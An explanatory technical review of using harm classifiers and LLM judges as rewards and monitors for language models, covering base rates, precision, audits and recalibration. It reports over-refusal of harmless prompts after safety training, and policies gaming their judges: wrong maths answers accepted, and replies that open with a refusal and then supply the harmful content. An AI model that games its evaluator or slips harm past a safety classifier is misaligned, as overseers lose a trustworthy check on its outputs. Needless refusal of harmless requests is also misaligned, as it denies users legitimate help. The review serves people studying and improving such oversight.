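A classifier's biases can almost remove a subject from a model's outputs while barely changing the model's loss, so a small change in loss does not show that the biases did little damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that their idealised filter can raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ on a text of n tokens. A classifier that flagged every text about female actors could make such texts ten times rarer, yet the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.023. The same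 bound applies to the optimum in the middle column of the worked example.

### Later work on detoxification

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) later used human annotators to test a detoxification method that dampens the neurons that respond most to toxic text. For 100 prompts on each of seven models, annotators compared continuations generated with and without the method. On average, they judged the treated continuation less toxic in 35% of cases, more toxic in 14% and equally toxic in 51%. This supports Welbl and colleagues' finding that detoxification reduces toxicity. It does not test their finding about false positives, because the annotators compared pairs of texts and did not check texts that a classifier had flagged.

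Other researchers have used toxicity classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) trained one on about 1.8 million online comments and designed it to reduce bias against texts that mention social identities. If the design works, it lowers the penalty on harmless texts that mention these identities, so training removes fewer of them from the model's outputs.

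Researchers also commonly train against one classifier and evaluate with another, as *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) does for toxicity. This avoids judging a model by the signal it was trained on, but it can lower the evaluating classifier's precision. Suppose two classifiers both have the error rates in the worked example and make their mistakes independently. If training removes everything the first one flags, 100 harmful and 8,820 harmless outputs remain. The second classifier then flags 90 of the harmful ones and about 176 of the harmless ones, a precision of 34%. Its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, so the drop in precision comes entirely from the lower base rate. If the two classifiers share mistakes, the second will flag fewer harmless outputs but also miss more of the remaining harm. Welbl and colleagues' output filter also used a separate classifier, which may account for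 some of the false positives they found.

### Penalties on harmless outputs

When every flag has the same penalty, 1 − precision is the share of penalised outputs that are harmless. In the worked example, this share is 17% before training. In the version where the penalty rises with the score, the share reaches 55% by the end of training, but false alarms account for about 32% of the total penalty because their scores are lower.

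Further training that removed every flagged output in the last column would eliminate 50 harmful outputs and 60 harmless ones out of 10,000, but leave the 111 missed harmful outputs. Welbl and colleagues were similarly unsure whether lowering the scores of their most heavily detoxified models even further would make the outputs less toxic to human readers or only increase the side effects.

The damage to harmless outputs is hard to see in the classifier's statistics because it looks like an improvement. The false positive rate in the last column falls from 2% to 0.6% because the model no longer writes roughly two thirds of the harmless texts that the classifier used to flag, not because the classifier has become better at recognising harmless text. To notice the loss, a developer would have to check what the model now writes in response to prompts that call for such texts.

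A reward for helpfulness can protect harmless outputs by offsetting the penalty for a false alarm, but it also tends to lower precision. If the false positives in the last column did not shrink at all relative to unflagged outputs, while true positives still shrank to 5%, precision would be 20% instead of 45%. Users would be better off because the model would still write the harmless texts. Low precision after training can therefore mean that training removed harm selectively, but every remaining false alarm still pushes the model away from a harmless output.

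## Experiments with harm classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the imitations' scores kept rising. These results are average scores, so they do not show which errors a classifier makes as the policy changes.

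Lee and colleagues measured such errors for harm. Their results are mostly reassuring for one judge and one form of reward, but they depend on reference classifiers, one of which had very low precision in the group of responses that mattered most.

### A commercial judge as the reward

The experiment trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps each. In most runs the reward came from Jev, the commercial judge described earlier, which returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful requests, 30% were borderline requests that only resemble harmful ones, and 30% were general instructions. By choosing this mix, the researchers largely set the base rate of harm. Early in the main run, about 10% of the responses to harmful prompts were harmful. If all the other responses were harmless, the base rate was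 about 4%, more than ten times the upper limit of 0.31% for GPT-5.4's replies in production.

The reward used the harm probability only on harmful prompts. On the other 60% of prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so the policy scored higher when it answered.

Jev's verdict counts as confident if the harm probability is below 0.07 or at least 0.93. Lee and colleagues chose these limits so that confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration items. The paper calls a harmful response that Jev confidently passes a confident miss. A cascade that sends only the uncertain responses to a stronger judge never rechecks these misses.

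Before any training, the researchers compared Jev with human labels on 1,609 responses from a public test set. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged none of the 1,342 harmless ones, though the true rate of such false alarms could still be up to about 0.2%. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard also erred mostly by missing harm, and each missed about half of the 30 that Jev had passed. If Jev and Llama Guard 3 had erred independently, they would have shared only about three of those misses. A newer version of Jev did little better, with 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms.

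### The share and the amount of missed harm

Two other judges labelled the responses during training without affecting the reward. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard labelled every response, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, labelled every response to a harmful prompt. In the main measurements, responses that Qwen3Guard labelled "unsafe" counted as harmful, and those it labelled "controversial" counted as harmless.

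Lee and colleagues define two measures, both for responses to harmful prompts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}} \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The paper calls the share the gate-pass rate and the amount the passed-harm rate. The passed-harm rate equals the gate-pass rate multiplied by the harmful rate, which is the proportion of these responses that are harmful.

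In the main run, the harmful rate fell from 10.3% in the first 50 steps to 3.0% in steps 150 to 299. In every 10,000 responses, the judge's confident misses fell from 148 to 54, and other harmful responses fell from 882 to 246. Confident misses rose from 14.3% to 18.1% of harmful responses because they fell by a factor of 2.7 while the others fell by a factor of 3.6. Taken alone, that rise would look as if the policy had learned to hide harm from the judge.

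If every response that Jev does not confidently pass counts as flagged, the share of harm that Jev confidently misses is one minus recall. A rising share therefore means falling recall, as the reweighting analysis predicts when training removes flagged harm fastest. The amount of missed harm, rather than its share, shows whether the policy now produces more of it. A falling share can be just as misleading as a rising one, since missed harm may grow while other harm grows faster.

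The paper calls it concentration when the share rises and the amount falls, and escape when the amount rises significantly.

### Results for three rewards

The table shows the six Llama runs that compare Jev's probability, a yes/no verdict from Jev (whether the harm probability is below 0.5), and WildGuard's probability. Each cell gives the early and late values, and every column except the last uses Qwen3Guard's labels.

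| Reward | Harmful rate | Share | Amount | Amount (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
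| WildGuard, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, including runs on the Qwen model, runs with an added reward for helpfulness, and runs with weaker or stronger optimisation. The amount of missed harm fell in all eleven, significantly in seven, and by gpt-oss's labels it fell in ten. The share rose in nine runs.

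With the yes/no reward, the amount rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other, and both increases were statistically significant. On the HarmBench benchmark, however, the yes/no reward looked like an improvement, because harmful requests succeeded 28.7% of the time before training and about 16% afterwards.

Lee and colleagues point out that the training algorithm learns nothing from a prompt if all eight responses to it get the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes/no reward and for 70% to 75% with the probability reward. They also note that when the rewards did differ, the yes/no values were much further apart, but the size of the gap probably matters less because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of eight.

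A yes/no reward also treats a response with a harm probability of 0.01 the same as one with 0.45. That alone should not make missed harm much more common. Missed harm rose by only 11% in the worked example with the same penalty for every flag, compared with 63% and 87% in these two runs. The increase in the runs could come from prompts on which Jev flagged nearly every early response, because the few unflagged responses could then become much more common. The paper does not test this.

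It is too early to blame the yes/no form in general. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini supplied yes/no verdicts on harmful prompts, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. Nobody tried Jev's yes/no verdict on the Qwen model. A split made after the fact also showed that, with Jev's yes/no reward, the amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental health prompts but by only about one point on the rest. With gpt-oss as the judge, there was no significant change on the health prompts. The early window also contained fewer than 60 harmful health prompts per run.

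With WildGuard as the reward, the two reference judges disagreed. Qwen3Guard's labels showed harm almost disappearing and the amount of missed harm staying flat. gpt-oss's labels showed missed harm rising in both runs and more than doubling in the first, where the increase was significant. Most of the responses behind that increase begin with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of the 310 late responses unsafe. A developer who used Qwen3Guard alone would have seen a harmful rate of 0.4% and concluded that training had worked. StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own grader, supports gpt-oss's result, since both WildGuard runs ended with a higher harm score than the untrained model. No human reviewed these responses, so gpt-oss may have wrongly flagged some of them.

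Each main condition had only two runs, and results varied widely within a run. In one Llama run that used GPT-4o mini's verdicts, the HarmBench success rate was 73% at step 100, 2% at step 200 and 8% at step 300. Both models are small by current standards, and training changed only a small set of added weights, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

### The human audit of missed harm

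Two annotators read 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty. In this audit, a response counts as flagged by Qwen3Guard if the classifier labeled it "unsafe" or "controversial".

| Group | Responses read | Harmful by the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both passed the response | 98 | 0.1% (reweighted to the training mix) |
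| Jev confidently passed it, Qwen3Guard flagged it | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev was uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |

The 13.3% in the middle row is 8 of 60 responses, with an interval of 5.0% to 23.3%. The amounts in the earlier table are based on Qwen3Guard's labels. Of the 18 responses in the middle row's group that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe, two were harmful, so counting its flags as missed harm overstates the missed harm by a factor of seven to nine.

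The base-rate problem also affects Qwen3Guard, the reference classifier. The responses that Jev confidently passes contain very little harm, because Jev detects most of it. In the late part of the two audited runs, about 1.1% of responses to harmful prompts were confidently passed by Jev but labelled unsafe by Qwen3Guard. If a ninth of those were truly harmful, real misses made up about 0.12% of responses and Qwen3Guard's false alarms about 0.95%. A false positive rate of 1% would look good on a benchmark, but here it produced eight false alarms for every real miss. The overstatement therefore comes from Qwen3Guard and is not evidence of false alarms by Jev, whose confident errors on the human-labelled test set were all misses.

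The correction also weakens the main finding somewhat. If about 89% of the counted misses are false alarms, the fall from 1.48% to 0.54% could largely be a fall in false alarms. True missed harm could have stayed constant if Qwen3Guard's precision on this group had been about 4% early on and 11% later. That seems unlikely, since harm was more common early on, which would tend to make precision higher. But the annotators read no early responses, so the audit can estimate the later rate of missed harm but not how that rate changed.

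The human labels are also unreliable. The two annotators followed the same written guidelines, but their agreement was only 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. One designated annotator's verdict usually settled disagreements. If a response instead counts as harmful when either annotator labelled it harmful, the figure for the middle group is 33.3%, and Qwen3Guard overstates missed harm threefold. The annotators never both labelled a confident miss harmful.

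Lee and colleagues also gave the responses to stronger judges. Ten of the confidently passed responses were harmful by the final label, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a blind spot that judges share. Because the labels are so contested, it could equally mean that several of the ten were not clearly harmful.

### Refusals and false positives

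Training against a harm classifier can make a model refuse harmless requests. The evidence in most of these experiments does not establish that the classifier's false positives cause these refusals, although they are an obvious possible cause.

With Jev's probability as the reward, Llama learned to refuse fewer prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and Qwen learned to refuse more. Llama's refusal rate fell from 28.7% before training to 25.6% and 15.7% afterwards, while Qwen's rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%. The two models were trained with different versions of Jev, but the versions agreed on more than 98% of test items, so Jev's errors can hardly explain the difference alone.

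The design also kept false alarms on harmless prompts from directly teaching the policy to refuse, because Jev's harm score did not count toward the reward on those prompts. Even with a perfect judge, refusing is a safe response to a harmful prompt, and a policy that learns to refuse harmful prompts may also refuse prompts that resemble them. False alarms on harmful prompts might still contribute to over-refusal. Of the 40 audited responses on which Jev was uncertain, human labelers judged 31 harmless, but Jev had given them harm probabilities of up to 0.93, which reduced their reward.

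A stronger hint comes from the condition in which GPT-4o mini decided the cases where Jev was uncertain, and a harmful verdict reduced the reward to zero. On the 40 audited responses, GPT-4o mini flagged seven of the nine harmful ones but also 18 of the 31 harmless ones, a precision of 28%. Llama models trained this way refused 49.7% and 39.3% of OR-Bench-Hard, far more than the two main runs that used Jev's probability alone. But the evidence is mixed, because one Llama run with WildGuard as the reward refused even more (59.1%), and the two Qwen runs with GPT-4o mini ended at 74.3% and 17.7%.

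The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a more extreme case. Training a 4B Qwen model with the guard model's verdict as the only reward raised its refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6% and its safety score, as measured by another judge, from 47.5% to 99.7%. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. The report attributes the high refusal rate to an objective that rewards only safety. All the training prompts were harmful, so even a classifier without false positives would have rewarded refusing every one. Adding a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty to the reward lowered the refusal rate to 5.3% and the safety score to 86.5%, still above the original 47.5%.

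Apart from the refusals, the Llama models trained on Jev's probability did worse on general instructions, where a pairwise judge preferred their answers to the untrained model's in only 23% and 34% of comparisons. When the reward included a helpfulness term for non-harmful prompts, the judge preferred their answers in 59% and 53% of comparisons, and the HarmBench success rate was at most 3.3% at the end of training.

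*PROBE* (2026) documents false positives much better. It trains agents to find violations of written rules in the behaviour of other AI agents, and a language-model judge contributed to the reward. On 207 cases where human annotators agreed, the judge flagged 159 as violations and the humans only 42. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations, which gives a precision of 24% and a recall of 90%. Precision was low mainly because the judge wrongly flagged 73% of the cases without a violation, not because violations were rare, since they made up a fifth of the cases.

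### Judges of correctness as the policy changes

Few studies measure a judge's errors on a changing policy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards and found that almost all the error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. Most of the direct measurements involve judging correctness rather than harm, because every output can be checked against an answer key. A wrong answer that the judge accepts corresponds to a harmful output that a harm classifier misses.

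*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a 27B model to judge a 1.7B policy's mathematics answers without seeing the answer key. The researchers calibrated the judge's probabilities on 1,024 answers from four other models and then froze them. The judge stayed accurate as the policy changed. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, with no upward drift. A second judge, which used the same 27B model's next-word probabilities, had about twice the calibration error. Training raised the policy's accuracy on a standard test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and 72.8% for training on random rewards.

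Calibration was worse when the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. In that experiment, 17% of answers were correct, but the judge's average probability of correctness was 28%. A base-rate shift would have this effect. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct, so the judge's probabilities should be too high where fewer answers are correct and too low where more are. The errors in both experiments fit this pattern. Hard problems also differ in kind from easy ones, so the base rate may not be the whole explanation. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so about four in ten accepted answers were wrong. The acceptance rate for wrong answers did not rise during training. All these results come from one run per reward, in mathematics only.

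In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found the opposite with weaker judges. Wang trained models of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on school mathematics problems against frozen judges, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Wang fixed each judge's threshold at the start so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. Three of the combinations show the range of outcomes.

| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Test accuracy, start → step 150 |
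|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |

Across all 12, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at the start and between 47% and 99% later. Average test accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. The accepted errors were often ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. One answer had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

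Rewarding the policy with a probability worked well with Jev, but it does not by itself stop a policy from exploiting the judge, since Wang's reward was also a calibrated probability. The quality of the judge probably matters more. In Wang's combinations, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start were exploited less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Their ROC-AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, compared with 0.956 for the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* on its policy's own answers and 0.954 for Jev on the human-labelled harm test, although that test is a curated set. Wang also trained without a KL penalty, which the other two studies used.

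The initial error rate alone does not reliably predict whether training will succeed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the deciding factor is whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they review, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The WildGuard runs seem to show the same type of error, because refusing first and then complying is a form of response that a policy can learn and repeat.

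*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to tracking precision. The reward is the number of checklist items that a verifier judges a response to satisfy. A panel of stronger judges checked the items that the verifier newly credited during training. With a weak verifier on medical questions, about 39% of these new credits were wrong at first and about 64% were wrong at the end, so the verifier's precision on them fell from roughly 61% to 36%. Precision fell for all three sizes of policy. Since a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it, the true precision may have been even lower.

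## Estimating precision and recall when harm is rare

To measure a classifier's precision or recall on real traffic, someone has to read outputs and decide which are harmful. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains about 10 harmful ones, though chance could make it 4 or 17. If the classifier caught nine of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 60% to 98%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take roughly 140 harmful outputs, which means reading about 140,000 outputs.

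### A worked audit

Suppose the earlier classifier, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, scores 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |

Before the audit, the operator knows only the totals in the last column.

Precision depends only on the flagged outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by reading a random sample of them. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 43 harmful outputs, which puts precision between 3.2% and 5.7%. A random sample of all traffic would need about 48,000 outputs to include 1,000 flagged ones.

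Recall also depends on the 100 misses, which are scattered among 979,120 unflagged outputs. An auditor who reads a random 3,000 of those outputs will find no harm about three times out of four, so finding none is weak evidence that misses are rare. By the rule of three, if none of n randomly chosen items is harmful, the true share of harmful items could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that share a sample of n would contain no harmful items about 5% of the time. For 3,000 outputs, 3/n is 0.1%, which allows about 980 misses. Recall could then be as low as 900 out of 1,880, or 48%.

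Recall could be even lower, because the 900 correct flags are an estimate from the precision audit, with a range of about 670 to 1,200. Even if that number were known exactly, the auditor would have to read about 40,000 unflagged outputs and find only about four harmful ones to show that recall is at least 80%.

### Sampling by score

An auditor can find more misses with the same number of readings by concentrating on outputs that scored just below the flagging threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged outputs fall in this band and contain 80 of the 100 misses. If the auditor reads 1,500 outputs from the band and 1,500 from the other 959,120, the first sample will contain about six harmful outputs and the second will probably contain none.

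The auditor must then reweight the results. Each output read from the near-threshold band represents 13.3 outputs (20,000 divided by 1,500), so the six harmful ones represent about 80 misses. That gives a recall of 92%. Without the weights, six harmful outputs in 3,000 readings would suggest almost 2,000 misses. In a simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs, each harmful one would represent 326 misses, so the estimated number of misses would usually be 0 or 326.

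This design improves the estimate but still can't rule out a large number of misses. If reviewers read 1,500 low-scoring outputs and find no harm, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of about 1,900 misses in that group. A policy trained against the classifier is also most likely to leave harm in the outputs that the classifier confidently passes. One remedy is to use a second classifier, preferably one that makes different mistakes, to choose which low-scoring outputs to read. The weighted estimate remains valid as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Weighting can't correct for a group that nobody reads, which is why the Polish comparison of seven classifiers could not measure recall.

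### Labellers' false positives

The audit so far assumes that its readers never make mistakes. If a labeller has recall r and false positive rate f, the share of outputs they label harmful is

$$\text{measured rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

If the labeller's recall r is 90% and its false positive rate f is 0.5%, a true base rate π of 0.1% is measured as 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. Lowering r to 50% only reduces the measured rate to 0.55%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language models as labellers, finds the same pattern across a range of error rates. The labeller's misses change the estimate by a fixed proportion, while the effect of false positives grows as f/π.

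The same labeller would make the recall estimate far too low. Among 3,000 unflagged outputs, they would wrongly label about 15 as harmful, which implies about 4,900 misses and a recall of 16%. The precision estimate is less affected because harm is 43 times as common among the flagged outputs as in all traffic. But f is probably higher for flagged outputs, since the harmless texts that trigger a classifier tend to look harmful to people too.

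Having a second person recheck every output labelled harmful is a safeguard that adds only about 15 readings in this audit. It works less well if both readers misjudge the same borderline texts. Measuring r and f and then correcting for them is harder, because a labeller's error rates may depend on the score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that if high-risk content is harder to judge, error rates from a convenient validation set will give the wrong correction.

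### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

An operator who knows a classifier's error rates can estimate the base rate without reading any traffic. The flag rate is πR + (1−π)F, and solving for π gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - F}{R - F}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen gave it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges, estimating R and F from a labelled calibration set.

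In the worked case the flag rate is 2.088%, and the correction returns exactly 0.1% if both error rates are right. Small errors in F change this estimate substantially.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.21% |
| 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 2.1% | −0.01% |

Almost all flags are false alarms, so the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. To measure the false positive rate F to within 0.1 percentage points, a developer would need about 75,000 labelled harmless texts from the same traffic. A test set with 1,000 harmless texts would measure it only to within about 0.9 points. The estimate is far less sensitive to recall, and assuming 89% instead of 90% changes it by about 1% of its value.

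A negative estimate at least shows that something is wrong, but researchers often replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether two review comments make the same point. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs in the calibration set, so the corrected estimate is zero whenever the judge matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs. When the estimate is of a harm rate, a reader could easily mistake that zero for evidence that a system is safe.

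*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of AI agents' conversations, with recall of only about 20%, flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero carries no information about how common defects are. That is slightly too strong, because if recall really were 20% on that batch, 1,000 conversations without a flag would limit the base rate to about 1.5%. But a judge with low recall may miss some kinds of defect every time, and no flag rate can reveal those.

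The correction also becomes unstable when R and F are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the denominator is then near zero. The paper considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the harm rate in a labelled sample and adjusts it:

$$\hat{\pi} = \text{harm rate in sample} + \lambda \,(\text{flag rate in traffic} - \text{flag rate in sample})$$

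λ controls the size of the adjustment, and PPI++ chooses it to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the labelled sample comes from the same traffic, PPI++ does not need error rates from another dataset. But it helps little when harm is rare. In the worked case, a flag is such weak evidence of harm that the best λ would reduce the variance by only about 4% compared with using the labelled sample alone.

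Auditing the flags is a better use of labels. The base rate equals the flag rate times precision divided by recall, so if recall is 90%, the audit of 1,000 flags puts the base rate between 0.07% and 0.13%. If recall were actually 45%, the true base rate would be twice the estimate. That error is serious, but much smaller than the error a slightly wrong F can cause.

### Recalibrating scores to a new base rate

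When an operator knows the new base rate, the odds conversion described by Elkan corrects the classifier's scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, show how to do it when the new base rate is unknown, using an iterative method called expectation–maximisation (EM):

1. Take the base rate of the training data as the initial estimate.
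2. Convert every score on the new traffic from the training base rate to the current estimate.
3. Average the converted scores to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with a small neural network trained on two equally common classes. When 10% of the new cases were in the first class, EM estimated 14.7% on average, almost 50% too high, and a method based on the classifier's error rates estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. They did not test base rates below 10%.

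EM depends on the classifier's scores being accurate probabilities for the training data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends correcting the classifier's calibration before running EM. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that this combination performs best in experiments, but notes that EM needs full calibration to converge to the true base rate.

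Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid this requirement by using only the classifier's decisions. They use labelled data to measure how often examples of each true class receive each predicted class, then solve for the class frequencies that would produce the classifier's predictions on new data. For two classes this gives the same estimate as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and they acknowledge forerunners of their method in epidemiology. The method works with badly calibrated classifiers, provided that R and F differ. They also derive a test for a change in the base rate, which relies on the fact that if only the base rate can change, any change in the flag rate means that it has.

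All of these methods assume that the make-up of harmful texts and of harmless texts stays the same. Suppose the base rate in the worked case stays at 0.1%, but users start asking about more sensitive subjects and the false positive rate rises from 2% to 3%. The flag rate rises to 3.09%. An operator who still assumes a 2% false positive rate would estimate a base rate of 1.2%, twelve times the true figure, and a precision of 36% when it is really 2.9%. Recalibrating the scores would then make the harmless texts look even more harmful. EM can fail in the same way, because it treats any increase in high scores as an increase in harm. Reading 100 flagged outputs would expose the mistake, since about 3 would be harmful instead of the expected 36.

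The opposite failure is harder to notice. If a new kind of harm appears and the classifier gives it low scores, the flag rate barely changes and the estimated base rate stays the same while true harm rises.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a partial remedy, which divides each class into subclasses and assumes that only their proportions change. This would cover a shift from ordinary to sensitive harmless texts, but not a kind of text that was absent from the training data. The paper's experiments used synthetic and remote sensing data.

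Correction without labels may achieve little even when only the base rate changes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested EM on Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues used as a reward, by resampling five labelled datasets to change how common each class was. Jev has no training data for these tasks, so the paper used Jev's average prediction on an unlabelled development set in place of a training base rate.

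EM reduced Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. On the other three datasets, the effect was not statistically significant. The improvement on hate speech is small compared with Jev's calibration error of 27.9 points on that dataset before any shift. Recalibrating with labelled data reduced the errors far more. Iqbal and colleagues note that EM cannot change a probability of zero, so a harmful text that a judge gives zero probability of being harmful remains a miss at any base rate.

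### Precision at assumed base rates

A developer with only a curated test set can still report the expected precision at several plausible base rates, allowing for the size of the test. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, does this for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The test contains 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. Most of the harmless ones, such as a bank's genuine warning or a friendly bet between adults, resemble harmful ones.

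For each of six harm categories, Tuzhykov calculates 95% intervals for recall and the false positive rate, then calculates precision from the low end of the recall interval and the high end of the false positive rate interval. The table shows the results for two of the categories, for English text.

| | Payment fraud | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.9% (77.4–90.2%) | 92.5% (86.4–96.0%) |
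| False positive rate | 0.0% (0.0–3.2%) | 4.3% (1.8–9.6%) |
| Precision on the test set | 100% | 95.7% |
| Lowest precision at a 10% base rate | 72.7% | 49.9% |
| Lowest precision at a 5% base rate | 55.7% | 32.1% |
| Lowest precision at a 1% base rate | 19.5% | 8.3% |

The payment fraud column shows no false alarms, but the service was tested on fewer than 120 harmless messages, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At a 1% base rate, that could make four out of five flags wrong. At a 0.1% base rate, precision could be as low as 2.4% for payment fraud and 0.9% for social engineering.

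These lower limits allow for chance but not for differences between the test and real traffic. Tuzhykov considers them pessimistic for ordinary traffic because the harmless messages were deliberately difficult. They may be too optimistic about recall, which was 93.6% on harmful cases written by Claude but 67.9% on the 28 written by Qwen, a model family that contributed little to the test. Recall was also only 63.6% on reports by bystanders. Tuzhykov's advice is to measure false positives on the platform's own traffic, since no test set can determine precision there. (The vendor of the service engaged the company that funded the study. Tuzhykov says the vendor could only correct factual errors.)

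### Correcting counts by category

Precision can also vary between categories of harm, so applying one overall figure to every category can distort their relative sizes. Lambros and Wilson (2026) faced this problem in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, when they ranked security risks by how often they occur. OWASP publishes widely used lists of software risks. Three language models sorted 6,639 incident reports into 20 risk categories or marked them as out of scope, and human reviewers checked a portion of the labels.

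Precision was 93% for prompt injection but 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text. These counts can be corrected in the same way as flag rates, by multiplying by precision and dividing by recall. At 13% precision, 100 labelled incidents contain 13 real ones. If recall were 50%, the true count would be 26. Lambros and Wilson make this kind of correction with a statistical model that carries the uncertainty in precision and recall through to the final ranking. Some of the ranks have intervals ten or more places wide.

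Their explanation is inconsistent about the direction of the correction. In one passage they write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections, but elsewhere they explain that such categories appear to have more cases than they do. The second account is right, because low precision reduces the corrected count and only low recall increases it.

The correction also depends on the quality of the checks behind it. All 323 direct precision checks came from databases of software vulnerabilities, so for 342 reports from a separate database of AI harms, the model started from an assumed average precision of 50%. One category had a single precision check, which left an interval of 3% to 78%. An operator who corrects harm counts by category would have the same problem, because the rarest categories produce the fewest flags to check.

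### Repeated audits of a changing policy

When training changes the policy, an audit applies only to the version whose outputs the auditors read. Pooling outputs from old and new versions would average their different precisions. Auditors therefore need fresh outputs from several points in training, whereas Lee and colleagues' audit used only outputs from the end. Ideally, the prompts stay the same each time, so that any change comes from the policy.

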